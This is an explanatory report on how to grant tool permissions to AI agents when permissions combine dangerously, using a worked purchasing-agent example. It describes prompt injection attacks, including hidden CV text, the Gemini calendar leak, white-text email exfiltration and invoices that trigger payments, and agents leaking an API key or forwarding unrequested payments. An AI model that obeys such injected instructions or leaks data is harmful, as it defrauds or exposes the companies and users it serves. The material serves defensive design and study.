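# Granting permissions to AI agents when actions depend on one another

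## Permissions, dependencies and a worked case

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, which are pieces of software outside the model, such as a search engine, a database, an email account or a payment system. The agent needs permissions to use these tools, and somebody has to decide which ones to grant. Permissions often depend on one another, so someone who reviews each one separately may approve a set that is unsafe as a whole. One permission may be useless without a second, or safe only alongside a third that allows mistakes to be caught. Two permissions that nobody would refuse separately may together let a stranger take money from the company.

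### Agents, tools and permissions

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards institute, describes an agent system as at least one generative model and software that gives it tools. In larger systems, a main agent hands parts of the task to sub-agents. The software first gives the model a description of each tool. The model responds with a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments, such as a recipient, an amount or a file path. The software runs the request and returns the result to the model as text, which influences what the model requests next. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, treats every such request, whether a simple lookup or a bank transfer, as a matter for authorisation,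 although the consequences differ.

A permission is the right to use a tool, or one operation of a tool, on stated resources. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, write it as a pair of operation and resource, so "read the supplier mailbox" is a permission but "read" alone is not. They distinguish it from the credential, such as a password or access token, through which the agent exercises it, and from the agent's effective authority, which is everything the agent can bring about. In their example, a user asks a coding assistant to summarise the open issues of one repository on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The task needs two read-only tools on that repository. But if the user signs in with an older, broad kind of access token, the assistant holds about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can reach.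 Any judgement about combinations of permissions has to start from what the agent holds, which may be much more than the user intended.

Surapani and colleagues set out five levels at which an organisation can limit an agent's authority. The right to send email illustrates them. At the level of the tool, the company decides whether the agent sees an email tool at all. At the level of the single call, it decides whether this step of the task warrants sending anything. It can restrict the arguments, for instance to recipients on a list of known suppliers. It can restrict the data that a tool returns, for instance by blacking out bank details before the model reads them. Where the agent delegates work, the company can make sure that a sub-agent summarising an order does not inherit the right to send one. Narrowing at any of these levels produces a different permission. An agent that may write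 only to six regular suppliers poses a much smaller risk than one that may write to anybody, so an analysis that lists both as "email" will get one of them wrong.

### Prompt injection

Many combinations of permissions are dangerous because of prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in untrusted content. Untrusted content is text the agent reads that an outsider may have written, such as an email, a web page or an attached invoice. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), an essay for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example from recruitment. A company has a model judge whether each CV meets its requirements, and one candidate adds invisible text telling the model to disregard its instructions and approve the CV. The trick can work because the model receives the company's instructions and the CV as one run of text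 and predicts what comes next, with no built-in distinction between the instructions and the material to be judged.

The attacker does not need access to the agent. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) distinguishes direct injection, in which the hostile instruction is part of the input to the model, from indirect injection, in which the agent later picks it up from a document, message or tool result. Either can change which tool the model selects, what arguments it supplies and how it interprets earlier results. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the fault as a mismatch of authority, because a web page's author may decide what the page says but has no right to redirect a reader's agent.

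The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) describes a leak that needed two ordinary permissions, reading a calendar and creating an entry. Researchers at Miggo Security sent a calendar invitation with an instruction in its description. When the user later asked Gemini, Google's assistant, about the day's schedule, Gemini read the invitation, summarised the user's private meetings and wrote the summary into a new calendar event. In many company configurations, the sender of the invitation could see that event. The flaw has since been fixed. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* (2026) describes a similar flaw in ChatGPT, also since fixed, in which white text on a white background in an incoming email could make the assistant send data to an outside server.

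Repairs of this kind block one route of attack at a time. Developers can also train models to rank their instructions above anything in the material they read, or mark that material so that models can tell it apart from instructions. Surapani and colleagues accept that this lowers the success rate of attacks. They add that a remaining success rate of a few per cent is tolerable when a chatbot only writes text, but too high when actions can't be undone, because an attacker can try again. David C doubts that a complete fix will ever exist. He compares the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a privileged program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf, and recommends that designers limit the harm a deceived model can do. That harm depends on the permissions the model holds when it reads the hostile text. He cites with approval a strict rule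 that a model's privileges should drop to those of a given party while it processes that party's text. An agent that reads mail from strangers would then have no access to privileged tools.

### Three relations between permissions

The simplest relation is a requirement, a rule that one permission may be granted only together with another. Some requirements exist for practical reasons. An agent that cannot read the accounts does not know what the company owes, so the right to draft payments is of little use to it. Other requirements exist for safety. An agent can release payments without checking for duplicates, but it will eventually pay an invoice twice. The duplicate check is a safeguard, a permission or check whose absence makes another permission unsafe.

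Permissions can also combine to produce something new. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives the example of booking a trip to Paris, where a flight reservation, a hotel reservation and an insurance quote together make a discounted package available, but no two of them are enough. A rule like this is called an enabling rule. Applying all such rules until nothing new appears gives the closure, which is everything the agent can reach from its permissions. Joint dependencies seem common. Spera found them in 42.6% of 900 recorded runs from two public benchmarks of agents that use several tools. Spera works at a company, Minerva CQ, and has a provisional patent on the method, so an independent count would be useful. The figure also includes harmless dependencies like the Paris package, so it does not measure how often combinations are dangerous.

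Enabling rules are facts about software, but the organisation decides which outcomes to forbid. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026) starts from a list of forbidden abilities and defines a set of permissions as safe if its closure, meaning everything that can be reached from it, contains none of them. An unsafe set is minimal if removing any one permission makes it safe. For example, an agent that can read the accounts and send email can send the accounts outside the company, but an agent that reports to the company's auditors needs to do this. Spera proves that two agents, neither able to reach a forbidden ability alone, can reach it once they pool their permissions, so approving each agent's permissions separately does not guarantee that the combination is safe. As Spera acknowledges, security researchers have studied this effect for decades.

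If the only danger comes from unsafe sets, meaning permissions that are dangerous to hold together, then every subset of a safe set is also safe, and withdrawing a permission can never do harm. This is no longer true when one permission requires another as a safeguard. For example, an agent that releases payments becomes more dangerous if it loses permission to check for duplicates.

### A purchasing agent

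Suppose a manufacturing company wants an agent to take over the routine work of its purchasing office. The company forbids two outcomes: confidential accounts reaching an outsider, and money being paid that the company does not owe. The agent could use seven permissions, each valued by the hours of staff time it saves per week. These values are invented, and the value of several permissions together is the sum of their individual values.

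| Permission | What it allows | Hours saved a week | Requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIL | Read the supplier mailbox | 4 | – |
| LEDGER | Read the accounts | 3 | – |
| SEND | Email anyone outside the company | 5 | – |
| VENDOR | Create vendor records | 2 | – |
| DRAFT | Draft payments | 3 | LEDGER |
| CHECK | Run the duplicate-payment check | 0 | – |
| PAY | Release payments | 6 | DRAFT and CHECK |

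Granting PAY requires granting DRAFT and CHECK, and DRAFT in turn requires LEDGER. CHECK saves no time, so anyone who ranked the seven permissions by usefulness would remove it first, even though it safeguards PAY, the most valuable permission in the table.

Three minimal combinations of permissions are unsafe even when the agent meets every requirement. The first is {MAIL, LEDGER, SEND}. Someone posing as a supplier sends an email containing a hidden instruction. The agent reads it using MAIL, looks up the confidential accounts using LEDGER and uses SEND to mail them to the address given. The attack needs all three permissions. Parkinson and colleagues cite this pattern under its common name, the "lethal trifecta".

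An agent with {VENDOR, PAY} can cause harm without an attacker. It could misread a document, create a record for a vendor that does not exist and pay it. Companies commonly assign these two duties to different employees because one person who held both could commit fraud without help.

With {MAIL, PAY}, an outsider's email triggers a payment. Surapani and colleagues describe a case in which a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text that requests a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the original task was only to read. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. The outsider could also be an existing supplier who wants an inflated bill paid. CHECK would not stop that payment, because the invoice is fraudulent but not a duplicate.

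The list is this short only because of three assumptions. First, the mailbox holds nothing confidential, so an outsider's email may make an agent with MAIL and SEND write foolish messages, but the agent has no confidential data to put in them. Second, the ledger holds no text written by outsiders, so an agent with LEDGER and SEND could send out confidential data but never reads a hostile instruction. Third, an employee examines and releases each payment when the agent lacks PAY, so {MAIL, DRAFT} is not on the list.

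The result depends most on the assumption about the ledger. In a real company, the accounts may well contain invoice descriptions that suppliers typed. {LEDGER, SEND} and {LEDGER, PAY} would then be unsafe even without MAIL. Since PAY requires DRAFT and DRAFT requires LEDGER, the company could not safely grant PAY in any combination.

All seven permissions together would save 23 hours a week, but they contain all three unsafe sets, so the company has to give something up. It can approach this choice in several ways. Under item-by-item approval, a person decides on each permission or action separately, though *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that many developers let coding agents act with little oversight. Labelling records properties of each permission, such as "confidential" or "can send outside", and a simple screen then looks for combinations of labels already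 known to be dangerous. A dependency graph holds the requirements and enabling rules, from which a program can compute what any set of permissions would allow. Constrained selection finds the set that saves the most hours without breaking a rule. The company can also divide the permissions, so that one agent or session reads the mail and another, which never sees it, releases the payments. Checks at run time stop a particular call because of what the agent has already read or done. For example, they could stop an email to an outsider straight after the agent has looked at the accounts. In set review, a person judges the whole group of permissions before the agent starts, and in plan review, the whole sequence of intended actions.

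## When item-by-item approval works and when it fails

With item-by-item approval, a company's administrator can accept or refuse each permission on a list before the agent starts work. While the agent is working, a person or program can also accept or refuse each call before it runs. Separate decisions like these are enough for some agents.

### The condition

Judging items alone is enough if every minimal unsafe set has only one member and no permission needs a safeguard.

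An agent's permissions are unsafe exactly when they contain a minimal unsafe set. Spera proves this for several agents that pool their permissions, and it also holds for a single agent. Suppose the purchasing agent could also ask for permission to publish the accounts on the company's website. That permission would be an unsafe set with one member, and a reviewer could recognise the danger without knowing the agent's other permissions. If every minimal unsafe set has only one member, a reviewer who refuses each permission that is dangerous by itself leaves only permissions that are safe in any combination.

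The same reviewer misses a minimal unsafe set with two or more members, because no member is dangerous alone, so the reviewer has no reason to refuse any of them.

VENDOR and PAY show how two correct judgements can produce a bad result. An administrator who considers VENDOR alone would reason that the worst outcome is a record for a vendor that does not exist, and that no money would leave the company because an employee examines each payment. Considering PAY alone, the same administrator would reason that the agent can pay only vendors whose records an employee created. But each decision makes the other's assumption false, because granting PAY removes the employee who examines the payments, and granting VENDOR means that employees no longer create all the records.

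A reviewer could avoid this by refusing PAY to every agent, but that would also deny it to agents that cannot create vendors and could use it safely. The reviewer would also have to know about the combination to see a reason to refuse PAY.

Safeguards cause a different problem, because no one can judge whether the agent should have PAY before deciding on CHECK. Practical requirements, such as DRAFT's need for LEDGER, are less serious because an agent that doesn't meet them does no damage.

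Whether an agent meets the condition also depends on which permissions are on offer. If the company never considered MAIL or PAY, the other five permissions would save 13 hours a week and contain none of the three unsafe sets, so the administrator could grant any combination of the five. Adding MAIL to the list would make some combinations unsafe, although MAIL can do no harm alone.

### Two ways of judging the seven permissions

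Suppose the administrator asks whether each permission would allow a forbidden outcome by itself, assuming that the company meets that permission's requirements. All seven pass. MAIL and LEDGER only read. SEND can reach anybody, but an agent with SEND alone has nothing confidential to send. VENDOR and DRAFT move no money, and CHECK only compares invoices. PAY, with LEDGER, DRAFT and CHECK in place, pays invoices that employees have entered, once each. The agent therefore receives all seven permissions, which are worth 23 hours and include all three unsafe sets.

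A more careful administrator keeps a list of unsafe sets of permissions and a record of what the agent already holds, and refuses any request that would complete an unsafe set. Each request still gets its own final answer. If the list is complete, the agent can never hold an unsafe set. But the permissions it ends up with depend on the order in which the requests arrive, as two orders of the same seven requests show.

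| Request | Mailbox first | Accounts first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | MAIL: grant | LEDGER: grant |
| 2 | LEDGER: grant | DRAFT: grant |
| 3 | SEND: refuse, completes {MAIL, LEDGER, SEND} | CHECK: grant |
| 4 | VENDOR: grant | PAY: grant |
| 5 | DRAFT: grant | SEND: grant |
| 6 | CHECK: grant | MAIL: refuse, completes {MAIL, LEDGER, SEND} and {MAIL, PAY} |
| 7 | PAY: refuse, completes {VENDOR, PAY} and {MAIL, PAY} | VENDOR: refuse, completes {VENDOR, PAY} |
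| Hours saved a week | 12 | 17 |

The mailbox-first order loses five hours because the administrator grants MAIL and VENDOR without considering what they will rule out later. Together they save six hours, but they prevent the agent from getting SEND and PAY, which would have saved eleven. This order is also a natural one to follow, since purchasing usually starts with an email from a supplier.

In 630 orders, each permission comes after the ones it requires. The agent keeps 17 hours in only 67 of them, and 13, 12 or 11 in the others. It keeps 11 when MAIL and SEND both come before LEDGER, because the administrator then has to refuse LEDGER, and the agent cannot have DRAFT or PAY without it.

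Requirements can also make the order matter. Suppose that, in the accounts-first order, the request for PAY comes just before the request for CHECK. The administrator refuses PAY because its safeguard is missing, then grants CHECK. VENDOR now conflicts with nothing, so the administrator grants it too. Swapping the requests for PAY and CHECK reduces the time the agent saves from 17 hours to 13.

The administrator could repair a poor result by changing earlier decisions, for example by withdrawing MAIL and VENDOR so that SEND and PAY can be granted. But this means comparing whole sets of permissions, which is no longer item-by-item approval.

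Order dependence is an old feature of access control. Sandhu (1992) describes the Chinese Wall policy, which is meant to keep consultants out of conflicts of interest. A new consultant may at first read the files of any company in the database. After reading bank A's files, the consultant may not read any other bank's, but may still read those of oil companies and insurers. The choice of first bank matters little if all the banks are equally useful to the consultant. But the purchasing agent's permissions differ in value, so granting a minor one early can rule out a major one.

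### A refused safeguard

An administrator can also make the opposite mistake and refuse a permission that the agent needs for safety. Suppose the administrator grants only permissions that save time, and so refuses CHECK. The other requests arrive in the accounts-first order. The administrator looks for unsafe sets but overlooks requirements, and so grants LEDGER, DRAFT, PAY and SEND. The agent still nominally saves 17 hours a week.

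The outcome depends on whether the payment software requires a result from the duplicate check before it releases money. If it does, PAY is useless and the agent saves only 11 hours. The company has also given up VENDOR, which would have saved two hours, to avoid combining it with PAY, which doesn't work anyway. If the software doesn't require a result, the agent saves all 17 hours but makes payments without the duplicate check.

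Granting only what the work visibly needs is usually sensible, but it fails for safeguards. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends attaching safeguards to each action according to its risk. Software may carry out low-risk actions automatically, a person confirms medium-risk ones after seeing the evidence, and high-risk ones need independent verification. If the company treated releasing money as high-risk, the duplicate check would be a condition for PAY, and nobody would judge it as a separate request.

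### Harmless calls that cause harm together

The same condition applies when a reviewer approves calls one at a time while the agent works. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes local violations from cumulative ones. A reviewer can see a local violation, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient, in the proposed call itself, but can recognise a cumulative violation only by relating the call to earlier steps.

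Their example is similar to the purchasing agent example. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only summary totals. The agent follows hidden instructions in a supplier's note and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for approval to send that file to the auditor. The user has permitted the tool and approved the recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. The reviewer would have to know what went into the file to see that sending it breaks the user's instruction.

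*Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case from Brown University in which nobody attacked the agent. A user asked a coding agent to copy a configuration file from another project into a new one, and later to publish the new project on GitHub. The file contained a private API key, a secret code that gives a program access to an online service, and the researchers had made the agent aware of this. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku from October 2025, copied the file with one tool call and published the repository with another, which leaked the key. The paper reports that this can happen with that model but gives no frequency, and newer models may behave differently.

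A reviewer would have had good reason to approve both calls. The user had asked for them, the copy stayed on the user's own machine, and publishing code is an ordinary use of GitHub. If the file contains only a setting for more detailed error messages, the same two calls are harmless. A fixed rule about publishing must therefore either block the harmless project or expose the key. Adam and colleagues replayed recorded sessions in a sandbox, which limits what software can reach, using one fixed policy for all calls. The sandbox allowed both the harmless version and the leak.

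The problem is worse when the user is hostile. In *STAC*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) tested 483 cases and found that chains of harmless-looking tool calls could lead agents to do harm. These attacks succeeded 91.2% of the time on average across eight agents.

Automating the review doesn't help if the program also considers only the current call. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which data went into each file. In scripted situations, it caught 69 of 80 cumulative violations, but only 16 when they removed its record of earlier steps.

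### What item-by-item approval does well

A reviewer who approves each call separately can see exactly what the agent is about to do. If the agent asks to send an email, the reviewer can see the address, text and attachment, whereas a company that grants the SEND permission knows only that the agent may email anybody. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that the service receiving a structured tool call can also identify the caller, check the form of the request and keep a record. These checks are harder when an agent clicks through a graphical interface. A correctly formed request can still contain wrong arguments, as when the agent enters one supplier's real account number on another supplier's invoice.

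Hossain and colleagues tested how much seeing an action's arguments helps human reviewers. They divided 80 volunteers among four versions of an approval screen and gave each person twelve requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. People who saw only a short description of the action approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests (55.0%), while those who also saw the exact arguments approved 52 of 120 (43.3%). Approvals of legitimate requests hardly changed, from 110 to 108 of 120, so the improvement did not come from reviewers refusing everything. With the arguments shown, the typical decision took about 23 seconds instead of 16.

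The size of the effect is uncertain because only 20 people saw each screen and the researchers call their analysis exploratory. Unsafe approvals fell further, to 32.5%, with another version of the screen that added the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps. The direction of these results fits the condition. Reviewers can spot local violations from the exact arguments, but they need information from outside the call to spot cumulative ones.

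Item-by-item approval also works without a model of the system. The administrator who refused requests that completed an unsafe set needed a correct list of those sets, and would have unknowingly approved any unsafe set missing from it. An accountant who has never thought about {MAIL, PAY} may still stop a transfer because the amount is ten times the usual one or the bank account is new.

Approval just before a call runs is also the last chance to prevent an act that nobody can undo. *AgentTrust* (2026) lists serious harms a single call can do, such as deleting a filesystem, sending secrets to an attacker's server or creating a credential that gives lasting access. It proposes checking every call before it runs, then allowing it, blocking it, issuing a warning or referring it to a person. When one call can do the damage, judging that call alone is the right method. Approving each call can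 also limit the damage from an earlier mistake. If the company has granted both VENDOR and PAY by accident, an employee who sees each payment before it leaves can still refuse one to a vendor that does not exist.

This protection lasts only while the reviewer pays attention. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) report that most of the five commercial agents they examined rely on frequent prompts, although users often grant too much when prompts overwhelm them.

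### A test for a given agent

You can check whether item-by-item approval is enough for a particular agent by listing the outcomes that must not happen and every permission the agent has or may ask for, then answering four questions.

1. Does any forbidden outcome take two or more of these permissions? It helps to start from the outcome and work backwards through what the agent would have to read, change or send.
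2. Is any permission harmless only because the agent lacks another permission on the list, or because an employee still does a job that the agent may take over?
3. Would taking away one permission make another more dangerous?
4. Could the same call be harmless or harmful depending on what the agent has read or copied before?

Item-by-item approval is enough if all four answers are no, until someone adds a permission to the list. If any answer is yes, someone has to consider the permissions or the calls together.

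All four answers are yes for the purchasing agent. The agent needs both VENDOR and PAY to pay a vendor that does not exist. PAY is harmless only while employees create the vendor records, and it becomes dangerous if the company removes CHECK. An email with a spreadsheet attached may be routine or leak the accounts, depending on where the agent got the figures.

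## Labelling permissions and screening for known dangerous combinations

A reviewer who considers permissions together faces 128 possible sets for the purchasing agent and over a trillion for an assistant with 40 tools. Labels make the task manageable. A company labels each permission once and compares each proposed grant with a short list of forbidden label combinations. It can then forbid one agent to combine outsiders' text, confidential data and a way of sending data out, without listing every mailbox, database and messaging tool that could supply one of the three. The approach predates AI agents, and Kirin (2009) used it to screen Android apps by the combinations of permissions they requested.

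### Taking an inventory

The inventory has one row for each permission, so "email six regular suppliers" and "email anyone" get separate rows. For each row, someone who knows the software answers five questions.

1. What can the agent read through this permission? Only what the tool returns to the model counts, which may be much less than the tool's own software can see.
2. Who may have written that content? A description that a supplier typed on an invoice is still untrusted content after somebody copies it into the accounts.
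3. What does the permission change, inside or outside the company?
4. Where can it send data? A tool that only fetches web pages can also send data, because the agent can put confidential figures into the address it requests, where the site's owner will see them.
5. Can anyone undo the effect?

The purchasing agent's inventory looks like this, under the first section's assumptions about the mailbox and the accounts.

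| Permission | Reads | Written by | Changes | Sends data to | Can be undone | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAIL | Supplier emails | Anyone | Nothing | Nobody | – | Untrusted content |
| LEDGER | Accounts | Employees | Nothing | Nobody | – | Confidential |
| SEND | Nothing | – | Nothing | Anyone outside | No | Can send outside; irreversible |
| VENDOR | Nothing | – | Vendor records | Nobody | Yes | Changes state |
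| DRAFT | Nothing | – | Draft payments | Nobody | Yes, until release | Changes state |
| CHECK | A yes or no | Payment software | Nothing | Nobody | – | None |
| PAY | Nothing | – | The bank balance | Payee's bank (amount and invoice number) | No | Changes state; irreversible |

The software behind CHECK compares an invoice with everything the company has already paid, but the agent receives only a yes or no, so CHECK does not need the label "confidential". When the agent uses PAY, the payment software fills in the invoice number as the payment reference. If the agent could write the reference itself, it could secretly include figures from the company's accounts, and PAY would need the label "can send outside".

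CHECK has no risky label, and nothing in the table shows that it protects PAY, so a screen that looks only for risky combinations would pass a grant that includes PAY but not CHECK. The company therefore has to keep the list of requirements alongside the labels.

Plain questions seem to produce more reliable answers than requests to grade risk. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) had a language model grade the sensitivity of office tasks as low, medium or high. A human reviewer graded 60 of the tasks and agreed with the model on only 60% of them, and "medium" caused most of the confusion. The reviewer and the model agreed far more closely on which permissions each task needed.

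People can disagree even about a yes-or-no label. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026), an audit of tools that can destroy data, reports that annotators disagreed about whether five of 60 tools were destructive. All five disagreements were about actions they judged reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project. Asking separately what a tool changes and whether anyone can undo the change avoids much of this disagreement.

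### Missing and false labels

A permission may have no labels because it is harmless or because nobody has examined it. If the screen treats unlabelled permissions as harmless, a careless or dishonest developer can get a tool through by labelling nothing. The screen should therefore treat an unlabelled permission as having every risky label until someone has answered the five questions about it.

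The official blog of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools, describes a default of this kind (2026). A developer can attach four hints to a tool: whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it interacts with anything outside a closed system. Software that finds no hints should assume that the tool makes destructive changes, is unsafe to repeat, and interacts with things outside a closed system. Programs differ in how strictly they follow these defaults.

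Missing hints are common. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) drew 400 MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents, at random from one part of the public registry. Only 195 started, and 1,626 of their 2,766 tools (58.8%) had no hints. Developers labelled either all of a server's tools or none. In a hand-picked group of reference and popular servers, 41.5% of tools had no hints, so a company that inspects only well-known tools will underestimate how often hints are missing. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) used a different sample and found hints on only 325 of 1,856 tools (17.5%). Only 7% of the tool descriptions in that sample included security guidance.

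With so many labels missing, the cautious default will flag most public tools, including some that an agent needs for safety. If nobody had labelled CHECK, for example, the screen would treat it as a tool that reads outsiders' text, returns confidential data and sends data outside, so this one permission would contain a forbidden combination. If CHECK were refused, the company would lose PAY as well. When a missing label causes a refusal, somebody should label the tool and run the screen again.

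Existing labels may also be false, since a server can declare a tool read-only and then use it to delete files. The MCP specification therefore requires software to distrust hints unless they come from a trusted server. The hints also leave out facts that the inventory needs. None records whether a tool returns confidential data, and a single hint covers both receiving text from outside and sending data out. In March 2026, the MCP project listed five open proposals for new or related labels, including one on trust and sensitivity written jointly by GitHub and OpenAI. Until software supports such labels, the company has to add its own.

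Programs that assign labels automatically can miss most destructive tools. *When Neither Side Confirms* examined 1,519 tools in 40 software repositories, and its human coders labelled 319 of them destructive. The automatic extractor found 188 of those 319 and flagged 54 as destructive. Poor labels also weaken the systems that rely on them. ChainCaps, which checks calls at run time, blocked 100% of attacks with expert labels and 27.3% with naive ones.

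### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

A company does not have to write all its rules from scratch. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, published the best-known one in June 2025. He warns against giving an agent all three of the following:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any way for text or images under an attacker's control to reach the model;
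- a means of contacting the outside world through which an attacker could receive stolen data.

One tool may supply all three. Willison's example is GitHub's MCP server, which let an agent read public issues that anyone may file, open private repositories and publish their contents in a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code). He notes that companies usually fix such leaks in their own products by blocking the way data gets out, but no company can do this for users who combine tools from several sources. He advises those users to avoid combining the three capabilities at all. He distrusts products that claim to detect 95% of attacks, since 95% is a failing grade in web security.

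Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, builds on Willison's rule but covers more kinds of harm. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- A: it can "process untrustworthy inputs";
- B: it can "have access to sensitive systems or private data";
- C: it can "change state or communicate externally".

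Some tasks need all three. Meta first suggests starting a new session, which removes the earlier text from the model's context. If the agent needs all three within one session, Meta says it should not operate autonomously and needs at least supervision, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation". An agent may also change from one pair to another during a session if this blocks the attacker's route. For example, it can browse the web first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate when it opens internal systems.

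The table compares the two rules on the three minimal unsafe sets and on one set that is safe under the company's assumptions.

| Set | Unsafe for this company? | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| {MAIL, LEDGER, SEND} | Yes | Caught | Caught |
| {MAIL, PAY} | Yes | Missed | Caught |
| {VENDOR, PAY} | Yes | Missed | Missed |
| {MAIL, LEDGER, DRAFT} | No | Passed | Caught if drafting changes state |

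Willison's rule concerns stolen data, so it misses {MAIL, PAY}, which could let an outsider take money. A company that used only this rule could grant everything except SEND. That would save 18 hours a week, but an email from a stranger could trigger a payment. Meta's rule catches the pair because MAIL brings in untrusted text, the payment system is sensitive and a payment changes state. GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems*, which applies the trifecta to GitLab's own agents, also counts the ability to modify external systems alongside access to private data.

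Neither rule catches {VENDOR, PAY}. Both rules defend against prompt injection, but an agent can invent a vendor and pay it without reading anything from an outsider. Meta acknowledges that its rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. The company could grant everything except MAIL, satisfy both rules and save 19 hours a week. That is two hours more than the administrator saved by taking the accounts requests first. The extra two hours come from VENDOR, which should not be granted together with PAY.

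To catch this pair, the company has to write its own rule, modelled on the separation of duties between employees. The existing labels are too general for this. VENDOR and PAY both change state, but so do DRAFT and PAY, which belong together. The company needs two more specific labels, "creates payees" and "releases money", and a rule that no agent may hold both. It would probably think of these labels only by working backwards from the forbidden outcome.

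Meta's rule can also be too strict. Drafting a payment and creating a vendor record both change state, so on a literal reading an agent with MAIL and LEDGER would have all three properties if it also had DRAFT or VENDOR. It could add only CHECK, and would save seven hours a week instead of the 12 it saves with VENDOR and DRAFT. But an employee examines every payment before releasing it, which is the kind of supervision Meta asks for. In Meta's own example, an email assistant may send a message once a person has validated the draft. If the company counts the employee's check as supervision, it can keep DRAFT. To keep VENDOR, it would have to add a similar check on new records.

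Soon after Meta published its rule, Willison raised a different objection in *New prompt injection papers*. Meta's diagram marks the combination of untrusted input and the ability to change state as safe, but he points out that this combination can do harm even without access to private data. {MAIL, SEND} has a similar weakness, since a hidden instruction could make the agent send other suppliers fraudulent messages in the company's name, which is not one of the two outcomes the company forbids.

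### Toxic flow analysis

Software can search for such combinations automatically. Invariant Labs (2025) introduced a method called toxic flow analysis. A toxic flow is a sequence of tool calls that would break a security rule. Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025) divides the method into two steps.

The program builds a graph of the orders in which the agent might use its tools. It labels each tool with properties such as how much to trust it, how sensitive its data is and whether it could send data out. It then looks for sequences that would cause a violation and scores them. For the purchasing agent, one such sequence is MAIL to LEDGER to SEND. The program can work from the agent's configuration before the agent runs, then add records of what the agent does.

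Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* lists the patterns its scanner looks for. A "data leak" flow, which is the lethal trifecta again, needs a tool that returns untrusted content, one that returns private data and one that can pass information to an attacker. A "destructive" flow needs only a tool that returns untrusted content and an irreversible tool that can do damage, and the reference's examples of damage include sending money. The two patterns flag {MAIL, LEDGER, SEND} and {MAIL, PAY}. They don't flag {MAIL, LEDGER, DRAFT}, because an employee can still delete a draft. They also miss {VENDOR, PAY}, because both patterns require a tool that returns untrusted content.

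Invariant Labs argues that securing an agent means considering every possible combination of its tools. A screen for known dangerous patterns can avoid that work by checking the whole grant once against each pattern, because any pattern in part of the grant is also in the whole. Safeguards still need a separate check.

Invariant Labs is the research division of Snyk, a company that sells security tools, and its announcement of the method gives no measurements of how many dangerous flows the method finds or how many false alarms it raises. Afsar cites discouraging independent evidence about scanners in general, a study by Chen and colleagues in which a manual check confirmed fewer than half of a sample of alerts from existing MCP scanners. Thoughtworks, the consultancy that published *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2025), still rated the method "Assess" in April 2026, well short of "Adopt",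 though it strongly encouraged teams that work with agents to use it.

The current scanner, Snyk's *Agent Scan*, finds the agents and MCP servers on a computer, retrieves the tools' descriptions, and sends the names and descriptions to Snyk for analysis. To get the descriptions, it has to start servers that run on the same machine, which executes their code. Snyk therefore advises scanning unfamiliar servers in a sandbox or on a disposable machine.

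### Evidence for the labels and rules for combining them

A tool's description is weak evidence of what the tool does, because the developer writes it. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) tests the benefit of adding stronger evidence. The study used eight harmless MCP-style tools and eight malicious variants, which kept the original descriptions but secretly did things like copying database records to a remote server. The ToolGuardian system collects evidence about each tool at four levels and turns it into facts, which work like the labels in the inventory. It then applies a set of rules to these facts to admit, restrict or reject the tool. Each row of the table adds one level of evidence to those above it.

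| Evidence | Malicious tools rejected (of 8) | Harmless tools rejected (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Description | 5 | 5 |
| Plus a record of the tool's requests to the operating system | 5 | 0 |
| Plus trial runs with imitation outside services | 6 | 0 |
| Plus analysis of the source code | 7 | 2 |

With descriptions alone, the rules did no better than chance. Watching the tools run ended the wrongful rejections, although every harmless tool still received some restrictions. Checking the source code exposed another malicious tool, but it also revealed powers in two harmless tools that were too dangerous under the rules. One of these tools controls a computer's command line and needs such powers to work. With only 16 tools, each decision changes the accuracy by about six percentage points, so the ranking of the levels of information is less certain than the finding that descriptions alone work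 poorly.

ToolGuardian also checks calls while an agent works. Its main version uses Answer Set Programming, a language in which a programmer states facts and rules and a solver works out what follows. In one example, an agent reads company records from a database and then updates a project on GitHub. Both tools pass the first check, and the task permits both calls. The rules still block the workflow because an earlier call reads sensitive data (the source), a later call sends something to an outside service (the sink), and no exception allows that flow.

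This source-to-sink rule is stricter than the lethal trifecta because it does not require untrusted content. It also checks only the order of the calls, not whether any records reached GitHub. A rule like this would block every email the purchasing agent tried to send after reading the accounts. The company would need an exception for an agent that reports to its auditors.

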